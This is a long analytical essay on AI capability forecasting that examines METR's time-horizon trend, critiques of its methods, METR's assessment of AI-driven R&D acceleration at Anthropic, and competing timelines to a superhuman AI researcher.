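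Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also mistakenly included a penalty that made all the curves too shallow. Fixing this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The human times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The best models' horizons depend on the tasks that look longest, and METR is likely to have overestimated the length of those tasks, just as the top scorers on an exam are likely to have had some luck.

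To estimate the size of this effect, METR added artificial noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is unreliable, because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. As a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

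About 15% of the tasks are public, so a company could have trained a model on them. Without these tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a public set of AI research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised answers in simple checks. The model is unusually good at optimisation problems of this kind, so METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

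*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) adjusts the human times for failed attempts. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong, many of whom would have needed longer. The adjustment raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's correction for noise lowers them by a similar amount, so if both are right, the published figure for Claude Opus 4.6 may be nearly correct only because the two errors roughly cancel.

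ErnestScribbler also found that if all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same number adds a constant to every logarithm, which moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

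This is reassuring for forecasting. If METR's time horizons are 2.3 times too long, the best models are 1.2 doublings behind where they seem to be. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach any given time horizon only about four months later than the published trend line implies.

An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would change the steepness of the trend. ErnestScribbler suspects one such error but lacks the data to test it. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would. This would make the harder tasks look too short, so recent horizons would be too low compared with older ones, and progress would have been faster than the chart shows.

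Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

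The early versions of GPT-4 had horizons of about three and a half minutes, so some of the doublings in 2023 and 2024 fell in the easy stretch, and a trend line that includes them may exaggerate progress in those years. But the easy stretch cannot explain the fast recent pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached an hour in February 2025. From there to Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, nine months later, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months, entirely on the part of the scale where Fithian found that METR's assumption roughly holds.

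### Testing a trend on newer models

A trend line tends to match the data it was fitted to, so a holdout test is a fairer way to judge its predictions. The forecaster fits the line to older models only, uses it to predict the time horizons of newer ones, and compares the predictions with the measurements.

METR's January table has new time-horizon estimates for five models released by May 2025: two versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Claude Opus 4. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their horizons gives a doubling time of 4.7 months. The table below compares this line's predictions for three later models with those of a seven-month doubling time starting from the same point in May 2025.

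| Model | Measured 50% horizon (interval) | Predicted by the fitted line | Predicted by seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) | 2.5 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) | 4.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | 5.9 hours | 4.0 hours |

The fitted line does better on all three. Each of its predictions falls within the corresponding interval, while the seven-month prediction for Claude Opus 4.6 falls below the interval. Someone choosing between the two rates in early 2026 would have had good reason to prefer the faster one.

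Even the faster line was too low for all three models. Progress may have sped up again after May 2025, or the measurements may be too high for models near the limit of the task collection. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was the 7 hours 38 minutes that METR got after correcting for noise, the prediction of 5.9 hours was fairly good. Three models are too few to show which explanation is right, especially because METR measured them all on the same tasks, so an error in a few long tasks would affect all three results.

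This test is also easier than real forecasting. METR assembled the new tasks after all five older models had come out, and a forecaster in May 2025 would have had only the old estimates. The test covers a forecast of nine months, so it provides little evidence about a forecast for 2029. A proper test of a three-year forecast would require fitting a line to models up to late 2023 and predicting those of late 2026, but there were few good measurements by 2023.

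Forecasters should choose the cut-off date before they look at the results, so that they can't try several dates and report the one that most favours their preferred curve. They should also compare the trend with a simple alternative, as in the table, because even a poor prediction can fall inside a very wide interval.

METR also used a holdout test to choose between curves for single models. It left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. A curve with the same steepness for every model gave the best predictions, which suggests that estimating the steepness, β, separately for each model, as METR usually does, adds more noise than information. Fithian's version of the horizons also predicted left-out results better than METR's. These tests show which curve best describes existing models, but even a curve that does well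 on all of them may not help predict next year's models.

### Other tasks have other horizons

In follow-up work on fields other than software, METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons, but from very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

If models' time horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software but grows at the same rate, that field trails software by a constant 6.6 doublings. That is a delay of about two years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and nearly four years if it doubles every seven months.

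The gap widens if the growth rates also differ. After two years, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months is about 100 times as long, while one that doubles every seven months is about 11 times as long. Horizons may well be growing faster in fields where developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning than in the rest. Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, and Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers have not focused their recent training on that kind of test.

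A trend in software probably gives too early a date for powerful AI, because powerful AI has to excel in most fields. The trend is still useful evidence about when AI could do most programming.

### Extending the line to two-week projects

The earlier criteria for powerful AI included completing at least 80% of projects that take a skilled professional two weeks, or about 80 working hours. For software, that means an 80% horizon of about 80 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon is about four hours and would have to grow twentyfold, or double about 4.3 times, to reach 80 hours.

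The best models would get there around March 2028 if their horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and around May 2029 if it doubles every seven months. METR's alternative curves raise the 80% horizon by up to a factor of two, which would bring these dates forward by up to one doubling time, to as early as late 2027 and late 2028. For a field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter, the first two dates would become about March 2030 and early 2033. All of these dates assume that growth stays exponential, but several other curves also fit the past data.

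Error in the doubling time now matters much more than error in the starting point. Doubling or halving today's horizon moves the first date by 3.6 months, while changing the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months moves it by more than a year. A forecaster with limited time should spend less of it on whether GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 30 or 50 hours, and more on which years and tasks to use for the slope.

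Cotra doubts that the time a task takes a person will still be a good measure of its difficulty at these lengths. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before. A month's work divides much more easily, and a project that takes years almost always consists of smaller pieces. If that is generally true, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces, and the time horizon would quite suddenly stop being a limit.

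She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project into parts that workers could do without that understanding might take two months. One of her colleagues suggests measuring long tasks by how many days a large human team would need. On that scale, a year of work for one person that a team could finish in three weeks would count as a three-week task, and today's agents would be closer to doing it than you would expect from their time horizons.

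## Deciding whether the trend will slow down or speed up

If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, March 2028 is a reasonable estimate for when models will reliably do two-week software projects. But each doubling could take longer as growth nears a ceiling, or less time if AI speeds up AI research.

### Why past data cannot settle the shape of the curve

A logistic curve starts out looking exponential and then levels off. If K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t0 the moment when the curve reaches half its ceiling, the time horizon h at time t is

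h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Long before t0, the logistic curve is almost the same as the exponential K × e^(r(t − t0)). At any moment, it equals that exponential multiplied by (1 − h/K), so at a tenth of its ceiling K it is only 10% below the exponential. At half its ceiling it is half the exponential, and at nine tenths it is a tenth of the exponential.

METR's choice of tasks alone often changes a recent model's measured horizon by a factor of two in either direction, so the best models could be halfway to a ceiling without any single measurement showing it. Several models in a row below the trend line would be better evidence. The doubling time also gives some warning, since it is twice as long at half the ceiling as it was at the start, but measuring it takes many months of new models.

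Faster-than-exponential growth is just as hard to recognise early. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year, the horizon is only 30% longer than under a steady four-month trend, but after two years it is 6.5 times as long as under that trend. After 40 months the formula gives an infinite horizon, so the pattern has to break down before then.

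When Epoch AI tested for acceleration, it also tried several curves that steepen continuously on a logarithmic scale. Two straight lines fit the data better, which corresponds to one exponential followed by a faster one beginning with reasoning models. But Epoch AI did this work early in 2026, and continuous acceleration might have been too recent to show.

### A published prediction of a slowdown

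Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a curve that levels off fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling and starts to flatten, was 6 June 2025, whereas METR had put any inflection far in the future.

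Models have already exceeded that curve's ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a curve passing near that result would have a ceiling below about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 4.8 hours on the same tasks in November 2025. The horizon of a working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is more than five times the ceiling, even after allowing for METR's change of tasks.

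On the old data, the logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself. Models with horizons of a few seconds barely affect their measure, so a curve can get a low error by matching the latest few models. They acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

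Their second model is more interesting because it includes a reason for the slowdown. It treats the time horizon as a product of two technologies:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + second constant × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes mainly from larger models and more data, and reasoning ability from training models to work through problems at length. Each follows its own logistic curve. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several such curves, each starting later than the one before, can look roughly exponential until the last one levels off. On this account, base ability began to flatten in November 2024, but gains from new reasoning models obscured the slowdown. The fitted curve for reasoning reaches its inflection point, where its growth starts to slow, on 6 June 2026. After that, overall growth should fade unless developers find another technology that multiplies the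 first two.

There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose about as much between June and November as the older trend would have added in a year. Kinniment and colleagues also described capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" that month. The model allows some growth after the inflection, but it assumes reasoning could at most double the horizon from there, so another year of fast growth would be very hard to reconcile with the model.

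A defender of the theory could reply that the new technology arrived, perhaps as AI systems that help with research. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any continued growth can be credited to another breakthrough. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and said they were not offering a rigorous forecast of their own. Their general warning is still sound, because when a trend depends on a series of inventions, nothing guarantees that the next one will arrive.

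### Reinforcement learning, chips, power and money

Another argument for a slowdown is that developers can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning by taking compute from other kinds of training. This let them multiply its compute quickly while it used only a small share of the total, but it stops working once that share is large.

Suppose total training compute triples every year, and reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 10% in the first year and to 50% in the second. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 30-fold in the first year and 15-fold in the second. If the share stays at 50% after that, this compute grows only threefold a year. Because test scores rise by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in this compute, the yearly gain falls to about a third of the first year's. People who made this argument in early 2026 expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027,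 and the time horizon to go back to doubling every seven months.

The 2026 half of that prediction looks wrong so far. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the commentator dprkay guesses that reinforcement learning's share is now very high and may be impossible to double again. If so, most of the easy gains are already gone, yet progress is still fast, either because something else has replaced them or because their effects are still reaching new models. The argument could still prove right in 2027.

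Total compute also has limits. Amodei's yearly tripling implies 300 gigawatts in 2029, more than half of average US electricity use. Companies could pay for that only if revenue kept growing extremely fast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. He describes a cycle in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4.7-fold at an annual rate. That is enough to pay for a tripling of compute, but well below the tenfold growth of earlier years.

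Staff use of AI also costs money. According to dprkay, AI spending by OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day. If that is the price customers pay and the true cost is a tenth of it, the company spends about $190,000 per working year on each such researcher. Three more doublings would bring this to $1.5 million, so spending cannot keep doubling every five weeks for long, although cheaper models would help.

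People are another limited input. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in both training compute and human labour to slow, and progress to slow as a result, before counting any help from AI. How much progress slows depends on how much each input contributes. If larger training runs and better software contributed equally to past progress, the pace would halve once training compute stopped growing. Software would have to improve twice as fast to make up for that.

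### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing part of the research.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team worked inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, putting in roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic models for free, mostly to analyse data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access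 to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Until October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year. Since then they have risen nearly twice as fast, by about 29 points a year, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The table gives METR's estimates of the speed-up.

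| Estimate | New rate divided by old rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval rules out an unchanged rate, but one of the alternative methods lowers the estimate to 1.1. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's improvement look too large, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, so METR's overall judgment covers only well-specified tasks.

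METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but calls this very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The interviews help explain how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that for some ideas, it used to take a day or two to write the code and get the experiment running. Now that AI does that work, he tries more of them. Others give an agent ten ideas at once, or have it monitor experiments and take measurements that used to be too much trouble. But not everyone interviewed gave AI the most credit. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring, one of whom called it the largest factor. dprkay also counts a third who preferred an explanation that Anthropic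 redacted but METR labels a non-AI factor.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could say when Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. According to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to avoid helping other developers go faster. Outsiders can see the scores behind the 1.9, but not the evidence that rules out training compute or most of the evidence behind the 80%. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain quite unsure how to put it together. So publishing the redacted evidence probably wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

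Anthropic's public statements leaned toward understating how much AI had sped up its research, which makes the redactions less worrying than if it were trying to look faster than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic told the public that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two, though it thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

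A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety rules use it as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Other explanations for the steeper line

A single jump can look like a lasting change of slope. Suppose an index rises steadily by 15 points a year, with one extra jump of six points in the middle of a year, when a company releases a much larger model. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would rise by about 24 points. Anthropic introduced a larger class of model in this period, beginning with Claude Mythos Preview.

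Scores from later models can separate the two explanations, because after a jump the old slope should return. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out because they keep rising at the steeper rate. When dprkay allowed for both a jump and a new slope, the slope after Mythos was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raised the ratio to 1.69. So a larger model may explain part of the 1.9, but probably not all of it.

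The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's speed-up could therefore also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. If AI had added a second doubling on top of the first, the best models across the industry should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

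This explanation fits METR's lower estimate for all developers and explains why Anthropic's line looks straight on both sides of the break. METR's account is more complicated, because the non-AI causes of late 2025 had to fade while AI took over, without much visible change in the slope. METR may have good evidence for that in the redacted material, but a reader who can see only the public chart has no strong reason to prefer METR's 80% to nostalgebraist's explanation.

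Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to a third cause. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training models, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour includes work by AI. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli finds that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. One could still credit AI with the whole amount, since the company bought the compute because of it. For a forecast, though, the distinction is important. Anthropic has to keep paying for research compute, so that part of the acceleration is subject to the same limits on chips and money as everything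 else.

### Faster workers and faster progress

Figures such as "eight times more code", "four times more productive" and "twice the progress" measure different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025. It calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as it used to be, coding agents must still have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree with him.

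Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold productivity gain as AI assistance that the company would value as much as having its technical staff work four times as fast without any AI, including when thinking, writing and in meetings. According to the article, Anthropic's AI was very unlikely to be that useful at the time.

Even a true fourfold gain would not make AI progress four times as fast. Cotra (2026) explains the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, working backwards from a doubling of overall progress:

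1. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better software. If each contributed half in the past and training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software contributed two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three.
2. Better software requires both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of each, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast.
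3. Each improvement is harder to find than the last. After several months at the faster pace, researchers need still more help to maintain it, perhaps a tenfold gain.

The same steps can be used to estimate overall progress from a gain for researchers. With equal contributions, a fourfold gain makes software improve twice as fast and speeds up overall progress by 50%. A twofold gain speeds up overall progress by only about 20%.

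Cotra's tenfold figure is close to the informal estimate from Anthropic's staff that unreleased models make them about twelve times as fast. The agreement is a little reassuring, but people are poor judges of their own speed, and her figure assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. If research compute also grew quickly, the required speedup is much smaller.

A twofold speed-up attracts such interest because it could compound. Suppose the pace doubled over the past year, and each further doubling requires the same amount of progress as the last. The next doubling would take six months, the one after that three months, and all future doublings would fit within a year. Cotra similarly concludes from the simplest extrapolation that superintelligence could arrive within a year. But the calculation leaves out the increasing difficulty of ideas, a fixed supply of chips and the months that a large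 training run takes, each of which would make the later doublings take longer.

### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

Five days after METR's assessment came out, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts earlier. All of the authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028.

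They first estimated that about 80% of the increase in pace was due to AI. METR's factor of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9 over the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would bring the pace to 1.7 times the old rate. When they reproduced the *AI 2027* scenario in their model, that figure did not reach 1.7 until about April 2027. If METR is right, the real world was about five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

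They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | What it extends into the future | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's growing skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
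| Uplift per index point | The extra research speed that comes with each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | A cycle in which better software speeds up research without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only those runs of the model in which AI has brought the pace to 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it lets automation speed up progress further. That date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required the pace in May 2026 to have been only 1.2 times the old rate.

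The six methods mostly agree, but their agreement is less convincing than it sounds because they share much of their evidence. That evidence comes either from METR's assessment or from data that Anthropic supplied about itself. If METR has attributed too much of the speed-up to AI, several of the dates are too early. Tom Davidson's model also assumes that better software alone can sustain the cycle, which is one of the main points in dispute.

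The authors say the result surprised them. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would bring the pace to 1.7 or more by November 2026. They have looked for the mistake but have reached no firm conclusion.

A simpler calculation in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows why the finding would move the date so much. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over normal speed. He expected the gain to double every five months and thought full automation of coding would correspond to a speed-up of 20, or a gain of 19. Reaching that takes a little over four doublings, until May 2028. If the speed-up were already ten, the gain would be 9 and only about one doubling would remain, so the same calculation would end in spring 2027.

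When a model gave a result less than a 4% chance, either the model or the new measurement may be wrong. Suppose METR would have reached its estimate 90% of the time if AI really had brought the pace to 1.7, and 20% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who fully trusted the August model would then raise the probability of that pace from 4% to only 16%. Lifland and colleagues instead treat the estimate as roughly right and doubt their model. That is defensible, because the model rests on many guesses and METR saw internal data. But the February 2027 date comes only from rare runs of a model they think is wrong somewhere, so it deserves the least weight of the six.

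Other well-informed people moved their dates less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects mainly to the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that at least matches top experts at everything. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress usually think that even after that, AI will lack the data to master other fields, so METR's assessment should not change their minds. Amodei's definition of powerful AI covers most fields, so the same objection applies to citing METR's assessment in support of his date.

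### What would distinguish the curves in 2027

Scores from 2027 will be much more informative than fitting another trend line to the existing scores. The thresholds below are rough and apply to the change over the year, not to any one model's result.

| Observation | Growth is slowing | Growth is exponential | Growth is faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon, using only models from 2027 | Seven months or more, and lengthening | Two to four months, and steady | Under two months, and shortening |
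| Rise in Anthropic's index over the year | Well under 15 points | 15 to 30 points, at a steady pace | Over 40 points, mostly late in the year |
| Progress when research compute and hiring stop growing faster | It falls | It stays about the same | It still speeds up |

The first row also provides a check on METR's assessment. A pace 1.9 times as fast should cut a doubling time of 3.6 months to about 1.9 months. The reported 3.6 months doesn't yet reflect that speedup, perhaps because it averages models from several years and companies. If the time horizon of Anthropic's newest models still doubles only every three or four months in 2027, the index probably exaggerated the acceleration.

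Telling the curves apart will take most of the year. Over six months, the horizon would grow 1.8-fold with a seven-month doubling time and 3.2-fold with a 3.6-month one, a difference within the measurement error. Over twelve months, it would grow 3.3-fold and tenfold at those rates, and about 80-fold with a 1.9-month doubling time. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon would reach about 130, 400 or 3,200 hours. METR has few tasks long enough to measure even a 130-hour horizon, so forecasters may have to rely mostly on the capability index.

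Anthropic's index can also test nostalgebraist's explanation. If the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, the slope should stay near 29 points a year or decline. A second clear increase in the slope, at Anthropic or at OpenAI, would be hard to explain that way and would be evidence that help from AI is compounding. That evidence would be stronger if the scores included unreleased models and an outside group had checked how much research compute the company added.

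A deliberate pause would make all of these tests harder to interpret. If the leading developers hold back their training runs in 2027, as Amodei urged in September, scores will flatten whether or not the technology has reached a limit. Forecasters should then compare each model's scores with the compute used to train it, because a company that gets the same gains from less compute is still improving its software.

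## Judging how far test results carry over to real work

The trend line that reaches two-week software projects in March 2028 describes performance on METR's test tasks. An employer would want to know whether a model that passes those tests can do the same amount of ordinary work. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published internal data that help answer this.

### Why tests may overstate what AI can do at work

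METR listed five ways its original tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses the list in a broader attack on the time horizon. A computer scores every task, so each needs a definite answer. The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. It seldom has to be careful with a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. Nothing changes during the task unless the model changes it. This description fits repairing a known bug well, but not getting three departments to agree on a new billing system.

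METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that make real work hard. No model in the original 2025 study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. The figure would have been a useful warning on METR's famous chart, but it is a poor guide to current models because the ones tested are well over a year old.

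METR's engineers solved problems in METR's own code 5 to 18 times as fast as the outsiders it timed. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the outsiders spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If the engineers had the same speed advantage on longer tasks, a model that completes a "five-hour" task would be doing 17 minutes to an hour of an experienced employee's work.

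Witkin concludes that the graph "cannot be saved". That goes too far, because the doubling time would not change if the human times were all wrong by the same factor. Witkin replies that experts would save the most time on long tasks, so the true trend would be flatter. ErnestScribbler suspected an error in the opposite direction, and neither has the data to settle it.

Test designers' choices matter too, because work that nobody knows how to turn into a test never enters the collection. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs with prices attached. OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed. METR also found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on reading a screen than for software tasks.

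### Why tests may understate it

METR's time horizons measure what an agent achieves in a single attempt, but companies often run many agents together. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The median use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. A model that fails a long task alone might complete it with a budget that large, or when several copies divide the work.

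Repeated attempts help as well. If a model succeeds 35% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 88%. But this helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked. Attempts are also not really independent, since GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon.

Most tests also leave out the person who would be working with the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that included people. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

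Random assignment makes this better evidence than researchers' guesses about their own speed. However, a script's running time is very easy to measure, and METR had already chosen the goal, while much of a researcher's job is deciding which goals are worth eight hours of work.

Tests can also be too easy. In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

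### What the companies measured in their own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a post of 6 September 2026, studied tasks that the company's researchers were already giving to coding agents, rather than a specially designed test. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome and grouped the rest by how long a human would probably have needed. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

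On 18 November OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration* (2026), this time subtitled "The jagged frontier". The Rundown AI gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task without anyone stepping in.

| Time a human would need | Success rate in March 2026 | Success rate in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these rates into rough time horizons if we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints. The 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon was about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, but these figures are much less certain because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the table.

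The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which tasks to keep away from the agents, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved. They may also have given better models harder tasks of the same length, which would lower the success rate. OpenAI's September post describes a shift towards higher-level and longer tasks, so the second effect could be large.

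The averages hide big differences between kinds of work. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks in inference (running a finished model). Programmers can usually test such code automatically, so agents can struggle even with tasks that are easy to check.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be very useful. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

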